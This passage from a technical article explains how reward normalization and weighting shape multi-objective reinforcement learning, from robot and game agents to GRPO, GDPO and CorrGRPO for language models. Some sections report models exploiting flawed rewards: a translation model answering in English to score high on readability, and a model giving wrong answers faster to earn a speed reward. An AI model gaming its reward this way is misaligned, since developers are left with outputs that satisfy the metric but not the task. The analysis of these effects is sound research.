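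Another option is to calculate the statistics once and keep them. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which describes training a medical language model, attributes oscillations early in training to rapidly changing means and variances, and freezes both. Freezing keeps the exchange rate between rewards constant, but that rate depends on how the model behaved when the statistics were calculated. If the model met one yes-or-no criterion half the time and another 99% of the time, the standard deviations of the two rewards are 0.5 and about 0.1. At equal weights, an improvement of one percentage point on the second criterion then counts about five times as much as on the first.

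*K-Score* (2026) instead replaces the running averages with a Kalman filter, which tracks a changing quantity and estimates its own uncertainty. It criticizes running averages for depending on arbitrary decay rates and window lengths. A better estimate should reduce sudden changes in scale, but if each objective has its own scale, the exchange rate between them will still change whenever the agent's behaviour affects the rewards.

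### What normalization cannot decide

Every scheme implies an exchange rate, even if the designer never chose one. These are the rates at equal weights, with the winning policy in brackets:

| Scheme | What counts as equal | Policies A to D | With E added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 parcel and 1 kWh | 1 (D) | 1 (D) |
| Division by the best values | 1% of the best result on each | 50 (A) | 50.5 (A) |
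| Division by C's results | 1% of C's result on each | 12.9 (B) | 12.9 (B) |
| Range of the available policies | The full range of each | 6 (C) | 1.5 (D) |
| Range fixed in advance | 120 parcels and 15 kWh | 8 (B) | 8 (B) |
| Standardization, one day per policy | One standard deviation of each | 6.1 (C) | 1.6 (D) |

Equal weights can select any of the original four policies. None of the calculations uses the price of electricity or the profit on a parcel, so they can't show which policy is right for the owner. The schemes that depend on the available policies also assume that an objective matters more per unit when it varies less. In the experiments of Rownak and colleagues, fuel use varied by only about 1% across the front, while catalyst ageing varied by 8% to 13%. With range normalization and equal weights, that 1% of fuel would count as much as the whole difference in ageing. This may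 be reasonable for exploring the front, but a fleet owner would want to know what the fuel and the catalyst cost.

If the objectives already share a unit, normalization can destroy a correct exchange rate between them. This would happen with the simulated truck of Pathare and colleagues, whose objectives are all measured in money.

A designer who knows the right exchange rate can still normalize, for instance to help a network learn, by converting the weights as well. For a rate of r parcels per kWh, the weight on normalized parcels should be

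w = (s_P/s_E) / (s_P/s_E + r)

At 4 parcels per kWh, range normalization requires w = 0.6 with the original four policies and w = 0.28 once E is available. The robot follows C in both cases.

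## Experiments with simulated agents

The calculations so far mostly assume that training finds the best policy for each weight. In practice, a learning algorithm has to search for that policy by trial and error and may not find it. Experiments with simulated agents show how much scale and spacing matter under these conditions, and whether agents that take weights as an input follow those weights.

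### One reward multiplied by 20

In 2020, Abdolmaleki and colleagues at DeepMind tested the effect of reward scale using a bandit with three actions and two objectives. Going right was best for the first objective, with a reward of 1, and going left was best for the second, with a reward of 4. Going up was a compromise. The team trained an agent on a weighted sum of the rewards for each of three preferences, then multiplied the first reward by 20 and trained it again with the same weights.

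| Intended preference | Weights | Action learned, original rewards | Action learned, first reward × 20 | Equivalent weights on the original rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 and 0.5 | Up | Right | 0.95 and 0.05 |
| First objective | 0.9 and 0.1 | Right | Right | 0.99 and 0.01 |
| Second objective | 0.1 and 0.9 | Left | Right | 0.69 and 0.31 |

After the change, the agent went right even when the weights favoured the second objective nine to one, for the reason shown in the last column. A designer who knew about the factor of 20 could have cancelled it by dividing the first weight by 20. The team's own algorithm, MO-MPO, needed no correction and learned to go up, right and left for the three preferences both before and after the change.

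### Limiting how far each objective moves the policy

MO-MPO has no weights on rewards. The designer instead sets a limit εₖ on how far each objective *k* may move the policy in one update. An update works as follows:

1. For each objective, estimate Qₖ(s, a), the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the current policy afterwards.
2. For each objective separately, find the action probabilities qₖ that raise Qₖ the most while keeping the average KL divergence from the current policy within εₖ.
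3. Train a new policy to match all the qₖ as closely as possible, with a further limit on the total change.

The solution to step 2 is

qₖ(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · exp( Qₖ(s, a) / ηₖ )

where π_old is the current policy and ηₖ is a number called the temperature. A higher temperature keeps qₖ closer to the current policy. The algorithm finds ηₖ by minimizing

η·εₖ + η·Eₛ[ ln Eₐ[ exp( Qₖ(s, a)/η ) ] ]

over η, where the averages run over visited states and over actions drawn from the current policy. If a designer multiplies an objective's rewards by 20, the best temperature also becomes 20 times higher. The ratio Qₖ/ηₖ stays the same, and so does qₖ.

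In a simple example, an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, and one objective gives a reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. With ε = 0.01, the temperature is 3.5 and the objective can raise the probability of the first action to 57%. If the reward for the first action is 20 instead, the temperature is 70 and the probability is still 57%. A second objective with the same ε that gives a higher reward for the other action would lower the probability to 43%. The policy that best matches both objectives uses the average of the two probabilities, 50%, so the agent does not change. If the second objective has an ε of 0.002, it would lower the probability only to 47%, and the new policy would choose the first action 52% of the time.

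A short calculation shows how this relates to normalization. In a single state, when ε is small, the KL divergence in step 2 is approximately σₖ²/(2ηₖ²), where σₖ is the standard deviation of Qₖ over the actions the current policy might take. Setting this equal to εₖ gives

ηₖ ≈ σₖ / √(2εₖ)

Each objective therefore pushes the policy in proportion to √εₖ · Qₖ/σₖ. This is nearly the same as a weighted sum of standardized objectives, with weights proportional to the square roots of the limits. Limits of 0.01 and 0.002, for example, act like weights of 0.69 and 0.31. Abdolmaleki and colleagues likewise describe MO-MPO as adaptive normalization that works for any preference.

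MO-MPO also shares a weakness of standardization, in that it gives as much influence to an objective on which the available actions hardly differ as to one on which they differ greatly. The delivery robot's designer could not work out from the ratio of the two limits how many parcels the robot gives up to save a kilowatt-hour, because that depends on the two standard deviations, which change as the robot learns.

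The team usually chose limits between 0.001 and 0.1, with equal values for equally important objectives. They recommend a higher limit for the task than for penalties on effort or force, because an agent can avoid most penalties by doing nothing. Very high limits make training unstable because the agent relies heavily on its early, inaccurate estimates, and very low limits make training slow. Multiplying all the limits by the same moderate factor usually has little effect on the final policy.

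### Results on harder tasks

In *Deep Sea Treasure*, a common test problem, a submarine moves through a grid with ten treasures. More distant treasures are worth more, and each step carries a penalty of one, so the Pareto front has ten points. The team trained weighted-sum agents with 101 evenly spaced weights. Every agent reached the front, and all but three found the best policy for their weight, but together they found only eight of the ten points. MO-MPO found all ten, but used three times as many runs. The team acknowledges that agents with better-chosen weights would probably have found the other two points, so the result is stronger evidence of a problem with even spacing than with weighted sums.

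For tasks with continuous movements, the researchers compared the two methods by hypervolume, the volume of possible returns that are better than a chosen poor reference point and dominated by at least one of the policies found. A larger hypervolume means better or more varied policies. Agents in both methods kept a separate estimate of Qₖ for each objective, so the methods differed only in how they combined the objectives.

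| Task | Hypervolume of MO-MPO relative to the weighted sum |
|---|---|
| Humanoid: run fast with little effort | +11% |
| Humanoid, with the effort penalty multiplied by 10 | +165% |
| Robot hand: press a block without hard impacts | +1% |
| Robot hand: turn a dial without hard impacts | +7% |
| Robot hand: touch, lift and turn a peg | 0% |
| Humanoid: imitate recorded human movement | −12% |

The large difference in the second row comes mainly from the change of scale. The researchers multiplied the penalty by 10 but tried the same weights as before, and the weighted-sum agents no longer ran fast. With the original penalty and the same few settings, MO-MPO's advantage was 18%.

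The objectives in the last two rows mostly support each other, so there is little to trade off. In the imitation task, the team argues that the weighted sum got its larger hypervolume from policies that put far too much or too little emphasis on one objective. The team trained only a handful of agents on this task because each run took a lot of compute.

Another comparison suggests that how an agent learns can matter more than how the designer expresses the preference. The team also trained agents in the usual way, with a single estimate of the total weighted reward instead of a separate estimate for each objective. In the running task with the larger penalty, separate estimates increased the hypervolume about twelvefold, and replacing weights with limits then increased it by a further factor of 2.7.

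Finally, the team trained a real robot arm to insert a peg into a hole without pressing hard. With a weighted-sum reward, using weights of 0.95 and 0.05 or 0.8 and 0.2, the arm at first improved on only one objective. With MO-MPO, it improved on both from the start and did about as well on each objective as the weighted-sum agent that favoured that objective. The team trained only one policy per setting, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

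### What later methods changed

A year later, much the same team moved the designer's preference to a different step. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, give each objective its own improved action probabilities, as before, but then weight them when fitting the new policy. The new policy minimizes

α₁·KL(q₁ ‖ π) + α₂·KL(q₂ ‖ π) + …

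They call this method DiME and consider its weights αₖ easier to interpret than MO-MPO's limits on KL divergence. MO-MPO works as intended only if it meets each limit exactly, which many common training methods cannot guarantee. DiME can use any method to improve the separate action probabilities, but it is independent of scale only if that method is.

One of their experiments shows how a difference in scale can make useful weights hard to find. The agent had two objectives, to earn the task's reward and to stay close to an existing policy that could already do part of the task. On three humanoid tasks, none of the weighted sums they tried did better than ignoring the existing policy. The team attributes this to the objectives' different scales and says it would have needed a finer search among weights between 0 and 0.25. DiME, which removes the effect of scale, did benefit from the existing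 policy, but its best weight still depended on the task. It was 0.25 on the humanoid tasks and 0.5 on two tasks with a robot arm.

Other researchers let the designer state a requirement in the objective's own unit. In *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2022) treat rewards and costs as separate objectives, and their algorithm learns which preference between them satisfies a given constraint. The owner of the delivery robot could ask for as many parcels as possible on 7 kWh a day, without knowing a weight or an ε. *Safe and Balanced* (2024) reports a better balance between reward and safety violations than this framework achieved. Its method changes the direction of each update to address two problems the paper identifies with adding objectives directly: the objective with the largest numbers can dominate an update, and improving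 one objective can make another worse. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead looks for the smallest update that improves every objective by at least an amount that depends on the designer's preference.

### Even weights against corrected weights

Finding only eight of the ten treasures with 101 weights illustrates the spacing problem. Jiang and colleagues measured it directly when they tested SURF, their method for choosing weights by distance along the front. They report the gap ratio, which is the largest distance between neighbouring return vectors divided by the smallest, and the relative deviation, which is the standard deviation of these distances divided by their mean. Even spacing gives a gap ratio of 1 and a relative deviation of 0. SURF and the method they compared it with had the same training budget.

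| Task | Weights | Gap ratio, even weights | Gap ratio, SURF | Relative deviation, even weights | Relative deviation, SURF | Change in hypervolume with SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Sea Treasure* | 16 | 17.2 | 1.45 | 1.09 | 0.08 | +111% |
| *Fishwood* | 11 | 1.75 | 1.12 | 0.19 | 0.03 | about 0% |
| *Mountain Car* | 6 | 75 | 3.75 | 0.73 | 0.44 | +25% |
| Reddit summaries | 6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 0.65 | 0.30 | +7% |

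For *Deep Sea Treasure*, the researchers added a KL penalty for departing from random movement, which gives the problem a smooth front instead of ten separate points. Evenly spaced weights produced a cluster of nearly identical policies and left large gaps elsewhere. In a plot of the submarine's routes for six weights, most of the evenly spaced weights gave similar routes, while the routes from SURF's weights changed gradually from trips to distant, valuable treasures to short trips.

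Evenly spaced weights did well in *Fishwood*, where an agent divides its time between catching fish and collecting wood. SURF spaced the policies more regularly, but their hypervolume was almost the same as with even weights. The problem has only two states and a fairly strong KL penalty, so small changes in the weights don't cause large changes in behaviour. A designer with a similar problem would gain little from correcting the weights.

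In *Mountain Car*, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and the designer wants it to escape quickly without using one of its controls too often. The gap ratio for even weights averaged 75 over eight repetitions, with a standard deviation of 97. SURF's was 3.75, with a standard deviation of 3.75. The ratio becomes enormous whenever two policies almost coincide, so the relative deviation is a better guide here. It fell by about 40%, a clear improvement but much smaller than the drop in the gap ratio.

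The gap ratio also doesn't measure how good the policies are. Jiang and colleagues tested a method that trains networks only for weights 0 and 1 and averages their parameters to get the policies in between. In *Deep Sea Treasure* its gap ratio was 1.04, the best of any method tested, but its policies were not on the front. Optimistic linear support, which looks for the weights where a new policy could improve the weighted sum most, had a gap ratio of 26.9, worse than even weights. Yet its hypervolume was 95% of SURF's, compared with 47% for even weights. A few well-chosen policies can cover a front well even when they are very unevenly spaced.

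The researchers did not rescale the objectives before measuring distances, so the gap ratios and SURF's weights depend on the units used for time and treasure.

The language-model test trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 500 million parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. One reward model scored the quality of each summary and another scored its faithfulness to the post. Each of the six weights got 12 rounds of training after a shared start, and SURF adjusted only the four middle weights. SURF roughly halved both measures of unevenness, but the standard deviation of its gap ratio was 5.35, larger than the average. That variation comes from scoring the same models on ten batches of 64 prompts, and repeating the training would add more. The test therefore shows that the method can work on a language model but gives only a rough idea of the benefit.

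Spacing the weights better does not help a weighted sum find points inside a dent in the front, because no choice of weights selects them. On two artificial problems whose fronts consist entirely of a dent, a weighted sum with 16 evenly spaced weights found only the two end points. Replacing the weighted sum with a nonlinear Tchebycheff function produced 16 different points from the same number of weights, with gap ratios of 1.66 and 1.86. SURF reduced both ratios to 1.00.

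### Whether agents follow their weights

The experiments on spacing train a separate policy for each weight. A single network that takes the weights as an input takes less compute to train, but it might respond to them weakly or in the wrong direction. De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested for this problem in May 2026 with three games. In *Tetris*, the agent earns rewards for clearing lines, dropping pieces quickly and rotating them. In *Snake*, 256 snakes compete for food, can eat the remains of dead snakes and lose a point when they crash. In the third game, a simplified multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA), two teams of five try to destroy each other's base.

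For each game and algorithm, the researchers trained 30 agents with different random seeds and selected the best. They gave the selected agent 30 evenly spaced sets of weights and recorded its returns. For each objective, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the ranking of the weights with the ranking of the returns. It is 1 if a higher weight always brings a higher return, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if a higher weight always brings a lower return.

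| Game | Objective | Reward per event | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tetris* | Clear lines | up to 1 | 0.87 |
| *Tetris* | Drop pieces quickly | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| *Tetris* | Rotate pieces | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| *Snake* | Avoid crashes | −1 | 0.96 |
| *Snake* | Eat food | 0.1 | −0.16 |
| *Snake* | Eat remains | 0.01 | −0.66 |
| MOBA | Gain experience | 0.0017 | 0.74 |
| MOBA | Avoid dying | −1 | 0.52 |
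| MOBA | Destroy towers | 4.53 | 0.06 |

In *Tetris*, the agent followed the weights on all three objectives. When the researchers moved all the weight to rotation mid-game, the agent soon began to rotate pieces much more often. In *Snake*, however, putting more weight on eating remains tended to make the agent eat fewer of them. The correlations for food and towers were not significantly different from zero at the researchers' chosen significance level, so there is no good evidence that the agent responded to those weights.

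The usual measures did not reveal these differences. The researchers compared the agent with one trained by PPO, a standard algorithm, on a fixed sum of the rewards. The PPO agent never sees the weights, so it cannot follow them. Yet it had a higher expected utility in both games and a larger hypervolume, at 1.17 against 1.02 in *Snake* and 1.33 against 0.37 in the MOBA. Expected utility is calculated by finding the best score among an agent's recorded results for each of many sets of weights, then averaging those scores. A good result can therefore raise expected utility even if the agent produced it when given quite different weights.

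Even a perfectly trained agent can have a rank correlation well below 1. On the eleven-weight grid, many weights lead the delivery robot to the same policy, so the correlation between the weight on parcels and the number delivered is only 0.86 with energy in kilowatt-hours and 0.50 in watt-hours. The values of 0.70 to 0.87 in *Tetris* could therefore come from an agent that responds to the weights almost as well as the game allows. Rank correlation also does not distinguish a smooth response from a jump.

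### Why a return may fail to follow its weight

De las Heras Molins and colleagues suggest that the low correlations may come from the training process, the design of the rewards or the structure of the games. Their data partly distinguish between these explanations.

The MOBA results provide direct evidence of poor optimization. The expected utility of the PPO agent was 2.31, compared with 1.69 for the agent that received the weights. At some weights, then, the PPO agent's result must have scored higher than all 30 results of the other agent, even though the PPO agent's training reward did not include the penalty for dying. The agent that received the weights had missed a better policy, and its weak response to the weight on towers may be part of the same failure.

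Ambadkar and colleagues propose a mechanism for such failures. On simulated robots, they found that the updates favoured by different objectives pointed in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps. Many algorithms, including the one in the three games, calculate how much better than expected an action did on each objective, then take the weighted sum of these numbers. Numbers with opposite signs cancel, which removed 60% to 65% of their total size. Some cancellation is correct, since an action that helps one objective and harms another may have little net value at the given weights. But a small remainder is easily lost in random variation, and the network may settle on the same safe, average behaviour at all weights. Ambadkar and colleagues limit the size of each objective's update separately and apply the weights afterwards. They report broader and better fronts with this method,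 which is stronger evidence for the mechanism than the amount of cancellation alone.

Connections between objectives can also weaken a return's response to its weight. A snake that survives longer has more time to eat, so a higher weight on avoiding crashes may bring it more food than a higher weight on food does. With three objectives, an optimal agent's return on one objective can even fall when that objective's weight rises, but only if the ratio between the other two weights changes. Every set of weights lies on a line along which one weight rises from 0 to 1 and the other two keep their ratio, so the return never falls along that line. If the weights are spread uniformly and the environment is fixed, an optimal agent's rank correlation therefore cannot be negative. Thirty sets of weights only approximate a uniform spread, but −0.66 is so far below zero that connections between objectives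 can hardly explain it.

*Snake* may not be a fixed environment, however. If all the snakes in a game receive the same weights, changing the weights also changes each snake's competitors. Those competitors may crash less often and leave fewer remains, or reach the remains first. An agent that responds sensibly to its own weights could then get a lower return.

The design of the rewards is a third possible cause, and de las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect it in the case of the remains. Eating remains earns 0.01, while the penalty for a crash is 1. One crash therefore cancels 100 meals at equal weights, and about 11 even when remains are weighted 0.9 and crashes 0.1. The reward for remains may be too small for the network to learn from, because errors in its estimates of the other rewards can easily be larger. In the MOBA, the reward for towers may instead be too large. At equal weights,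 one tower counts as much as about 2,700 experience rewards, so the agent may pursue towers at nearly every weight and change little when that weight rises. This would be a plateau like the delivery robot's rather than a failure of training.

Training separate agents for a few of the 30 sets of weights would help tell these causes apart. If their returns followed the weights, the shared network would be the cause. If they did not, a designer could multiply the reward for remains by 100 and divide its weight by 100, then train the network on the larger reward. This change leaves the best policies the same, so an improvement would suggest that the size of the reward was the cause. Otherwise, the likely cause would be the game.

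## Experiments with language models trained on several rewards

Developers also train language models on weighted sums of scores. The model writes a response to a prompt, several programs score the response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Most of the recent experiments with several rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*.

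### How GRPO combines rewards

For each prompt, GRPO takes these steps:

1. The model writes a group of responses, often between 4 and 32.
2. Each response *j* receives a total reward Rⱼ, the weighted sum of its separate rewards.
3. The algorithm standardizes the totals within the group. The result is the response's advantage: Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean(R)) / std(R)
4. Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the others, in proportion to the advantage. Developers usually add a KL penalty as well.

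If all the responses in a group score the same on one reward, that score cancels out in step 3, however large it is. A reward's influence therefore depends on how much it varies within the group. *MO-GRPO* shows that when the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward *i* and the advantage is σᵢ/σ, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward *i* and σ is that of the total reward. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the more variable reward almost entirely determines which responses training reinforces.

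The imbalance is already in the sum, as it was when the delivery robot's energy meter read in watt-hours. Dividing by std(R) does not cause it, because this rescales every response's total by the same factor.

### When readability outweighed translation

*MO-GRPO* demonstrates the effect in machine translation. The researchers trained small open models on the sum of two rewards, one for accuracy and one for readability, and the readability reward varied more. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters was supposed to translate English into easily readable Japanese, but it learned to answer in English. The readability formula penalizes difficult Japanese words, and English text contains none. When the model was asked to translate into Chinese, 69% of its outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 15% before training.

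The paper's fix is to standardize each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. If there are K uncorrelated rewards, each then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. With this fix, the share of non-Chinese outputs fell to 6%. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the resulting translations to the untrained model's 72% of the time. It preferred GRPO's translations to the untrained model's 33% of the time.

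When the researchers added a large penalty for outputs in the wrong language, only 1% of GRPO's translations had this fault, and the judge preferred its translations 71.5% of the time, against 74% with separate standardization. Much of the failure therefore came from giving top readability scores to text in the wrong language. The researchers also tried calculating each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older data, and keeping them fixed. This worked almost as well as recalculating them for every group, which suggests that a reasonable scale matters more than a constantly updated one. However, they warn that fixed values can make training unstable because the statistics differ between datasets.

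Their simplest test was a bandit with 50 arms. All three rewards ranked the arms in the same order on average, so there was no trade-off, but they had very different amounts of random noise. Standardizing each reward separately still found good arms faster, because it reduced the influence of the noisiest reward.

Giving rewards equal influence can also stall training. In an instruction-following test, one reward favoured long responses and the other favoured responses about as long as a reference text. With each reward standardized separately, a Qwen model scored 5.51 and 0.44 on the two after training, barely changed from 5.55 and 0.42 before. *MO-GRPO* presents this as the right outcome when both rewards matter, but its formula implies the same outcome for any two opposed rewards. If their correlation is ρ, each has a correlation of √((1+ρ)/2) with the advantage, which is only 0.32 at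 ρ = −0.8. At equal weights, the two mostly cancel, regardless of which compromise the developer wanted. The researchers left unequal weights to future work.

### Why NVIDIA's researchers standardize before adding

*GDPO*, which NVIDIA published in January 2026, reaches nearly the same method by a different argument. Suppose a model writes two responses, and each can earn 0 or 1 on each of two rewards. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.707, so the advantages are −0.707 and 0.707. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.414, so the advantages are the same. A response that satisfies both rewards therefore gets no more reinforcement than one that satisfies only one.

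GDPO standardizes each reward separately, then applies the weights:

Aⱼ = w₁·(r₁ⱼ − mean(r₁))/std(r₁) + w₂·(r₂ⱼ − mean(r₂))/std(r₂) + …

Totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of ±0.707, but totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.414. A final step then standardizes these advantages across the whole batch of prompts, so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

The paper also counts the different advantage values each method can produce, and finds many more with GDPO. The developer did not ask for some of these distinctions. Suppose that, of four responses to a mathematics question, one is correct but too long, two are short but wrong, and one is both wrong and too long. With equal weights, the first three have the same total, and GRPO gives each an advantage of 0.5. GDPO gives 0.63 to the correct response and 0.37 to each of the short ones. It favours the correct response because only one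 response in four was correct while half were short, which gave the correctness reward the smaller standard deviation. If two had been correct and only one short, GDPO would have favoured the short one.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case for GDPO with continuous rewards. The researchers train models to describe images, with rewards for the descriptions' precision, coverage and language. They prove that GRPO cannot distinguish responses with the same total reward, and treat this as a defect. But for a developer who chose the weights deliberately, responses with the same total are equally good.

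The practical results mostly favour GDPO. When models with 1.5 billion parameters learned to call external tools, those trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs and used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. The researchers also trained three models on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, and tested them on five benchmarks. GDPO led to fewer overlong responses in all 15 comparisons, and its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one. Ye and colleagues also report better results than with GRPO.

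### What a weight becomes after standardization

A pass/fail reward that a fraction p of the responses earn has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). After standardization, the difference between passing and failing is therefore

w / √(p(1−p))

At p = 1/2 the nominal weight w is multiplied by 2, and at p = 1/16 or 15/16 by 4.1. If all responses pass or all fail, the standardized reward is zero for every response and drops out. Here is what happens with equal nominal weights in groups of 16 responses:

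| Correct responses | Responses within the length limit | Effective weight on correctness | Effective weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 8 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 2.0 |

In the first row, staying within the limit counts about twice as much as a correct answer, while in the third it counts about half as much. So the relative importance of the two rewards differs between prompts. It also changes as the model learns, because success rates change. The final standardization across the batch doesn't undo this, since it divides all the rewards by the same number.

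A short calculation shows what the model is maximizing instead of the weighted sum. With large groups, and ignoring the KL penalty and limits on step size, training with unstandardized rewards moves the model in the direction that increases w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ fastest. Standardization divides each part by √(pᵢ(1−pᵢ)), which gives the direction that increases

2w₁·arcsin(√p₁) + 2w₂·arcsin(√p₂)

This curve is steepest near 0 and 1. Raising a success rate from 90% to 100% counts 3.2 times as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. This may partly explain why GDPO reduced length violations further than GRPO did. Once a model stays within the limit nearly every time, GDPO penalizes the rare exceptions heavily.

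### Cutting the weight on length

*GDPO* also tests whether developers can control a model through the reward weights. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems, with 16 responses per problem. Each response received a reward of 1 if its answer was correct and another 1 if it was at most 4,000 tokens long. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on length. They then repeated the experiments with a conditional length reward, which a response received only if its answer was also correct.

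The table shows the share of overlong responses on AIME, a difficult competition, with accuracy in brackets. Before training, 85.6% of the responses were too long and 55.4% were correct.

| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional reward | GDPO, conditional reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% (50.2%) | 0.2% (53.1%) | 29.2% (53.3%) | 12.3% (57.7%) |
| 0.75 | 2.5% (51.2%) | 1.5% (54.4%) | 38.3% (55.5%) | 31.9% (56.0%) |
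| 0.5 | 2.3% (52.1%) | 0.8% (53.8%) | 43.8% (56.5%) | 32.1% (57.7%) |
| 0.25 | 4.9% (53.3%) | 3.9% (54.7%) | 51.2% (56.8%) | 32.8% (57.7%) |

With the ordinary length reward, cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the number of violations, which was slightly lower at 0.5 than at 0.75. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it. On MATH, an easier benchmark, the rate under GRPO stayed between 0.3% and 0.6% at all four weights. These small differences are uncertain. AIME has 30 questions and the model answered each 16 times, so the rise from 2.1% to 2.5% is about two responses.

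The researchers attribute the weak effect of the weights to a difference in difficulty. Keeping a response short is much easier than solving a competition problem, so the model maximizes the length reward first, almost regardless of the weights. In a training run with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 of 500 steps, while correctness fell and recovered only later.

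The exchange rate offers a simpler explanation for the result under GRPO. Suppose a model can solve a certain problem with probability p_short within the limit and p_long without it. A short response earns p_short + w on average, where w is the weight on length, and a long one earns p_long. The long response pays only if

p_long − p_short > w

At w = 1 this is impossible. At 0.5, exceeding the limit would have to raise the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points, and at 0.25 by more than 25. On AIME, training at equal weights made the model's responses short and lowered its accuracy by only about five points on average. Few problems can have gained 50 points from extra length, so a perfectly trained model might also have kept nearly all its responses short at 0.75 and 0.5. Changing the weight between 0.5 and 1 would then have had little effect, as with the delivery robot between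 w = 0.34 and 1.

The same reasoning explains why the conditional reward had such a large effect. A short response now earns (1 + w)·p_short, so a long one pays if

p_long > (1 + w)·p_short

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem with a short response and a 25% chance with a long one, then at all four weights the ordinary reward favours the short response and the conditional reward favours the long one. If the model can't solve a problem at all, the conditional reward doesn't favour short responses over long ones.

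*GDPO* concludes that weights act more predictably with the conditional reward. This held under GRPO, where every cut in the weight led to more long responses and higher accuracy on AIME. Under GDPO, most of the change came between weights of 1 and 0.75, where violations rose from 12.3% to 31.9%, and further cuts hardly changed them. The conditional reward is also a different objective. It improves control by no longer rewarding short wrong answers, so a developer who wants wrong answers to be short as well would need another reward for them.

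### Why difficulty differs from scale

Both rewards in this experiment ranged from 0 to 1. If one had ranged from 0 to 100, dividing its weight by 100 would have restored the original problem exactly. No constant can correct for difficulty in this way, because difficulty depends on the prompt and on what the model can already do.

The weight on correctness also has no effect when every response in a group is wrong, because the correctness reward is zero for all of them. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 responses contains no correct answer 85% of the time. The length reward usually still varies within such a group, so it alone determines what the model learns from that group. Standardization makes rare successes count for more, but it can't help when there are none.

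Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, trained a model that writes several tokens at once, using one reward for accuracy and another for speed. They standardized the two rewards separately, but when every response in a group was wrong, only speed counted, and the model could improve its score by giving wrong answers faster. They therefore discarded prompts that produced no correct responses.

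How hard each reward is to learn matters less for the final result if training continues until the model finds the best policy for the given reward weights, because that policy depends only on the returns. In practice, training stops after a fixed number of steps, and a model that has learned to be brief may no longer try the long solutions it would need to learn to be correct. Researchers could distinguish this problem from a plateau by starting training with a low weight on length and raising it later. If the model ended up more accurate and equally brief, the original order of learning would have been what limited its accuracy.

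### Keeping the weights and changing the step size

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, disagree with equalizing the rewards. Their method, published in September 2026, keeps the weighted total as the developer defined it and changes only the number that divides it:

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean(R)) / √(sum of all correlations between rewards)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of rewards, including each reward with itself. Two uncorrelated rewards give √2 and two perfectly correlated ones give √4, or 2. A reward that doesn't vary within the group counts as zero.

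Since all responses in a group share this divisor, the exchange rates between rewards stay as the developer set them. Hu and colleagues prove that, apart from the KL penalty, each group pushes the model in the same direction as under GRPO. Only the strength of the push changes, which alters how much each prompt influences training relative to the others. They argue that GRPO wrongly lets the reward with the largest scale determine that strength. In their example with three rewards, one reward accounts for 91% of the total variance that GRPO uses.

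The two-response example shows how CorrGRPO differs from GDPO. If only one reward differs between the responses, the totals are 0 and 1, the divisor is 1 and the advantages are ±0.5. If both rewards differ, the totals are 0 and 2, the divisor is 2 and the advantages are again ±0.5. CorrGRPO therefore gives both cases the same advantages, which *GDPO* described as a flaw in GRPO. When two rewards always agree, CorrGRPO treats them as repeated information, while GDPO counts each of them in full.

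Hu and colleagues compared the three methods on programming, using seven rewards for things like valid syntax, passing all the tests and running fast. The weights ranged from 0.05 to 0.6. The table gives the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks:

| Model size (parameters) | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
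| 3 billion | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

CorrGRPO did best at every model size, and GDPO clearly beat GRPO only at the largest. On the benchmark that matched the training data, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 55 of 228 problems with CorrGRPO, 37 with GDPO and 36 with GRPO. CorrGRPO also beat GRPO at calling tools. In one test that scored models on both completing a user's task and resisting malicious instructions, CorrGRPO raised the combined score from 60% to 90% for the smallest model but lowered it from 80.3% to 79.6% for the largest.

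The comparison with GDPO may not be entirely fair. Hu and colleagues' formulas include each weight in its reward. If they did the same when running GDPO, standardization would have cancelled the weights, and valid syntax would have counted as much as passing all the tests.

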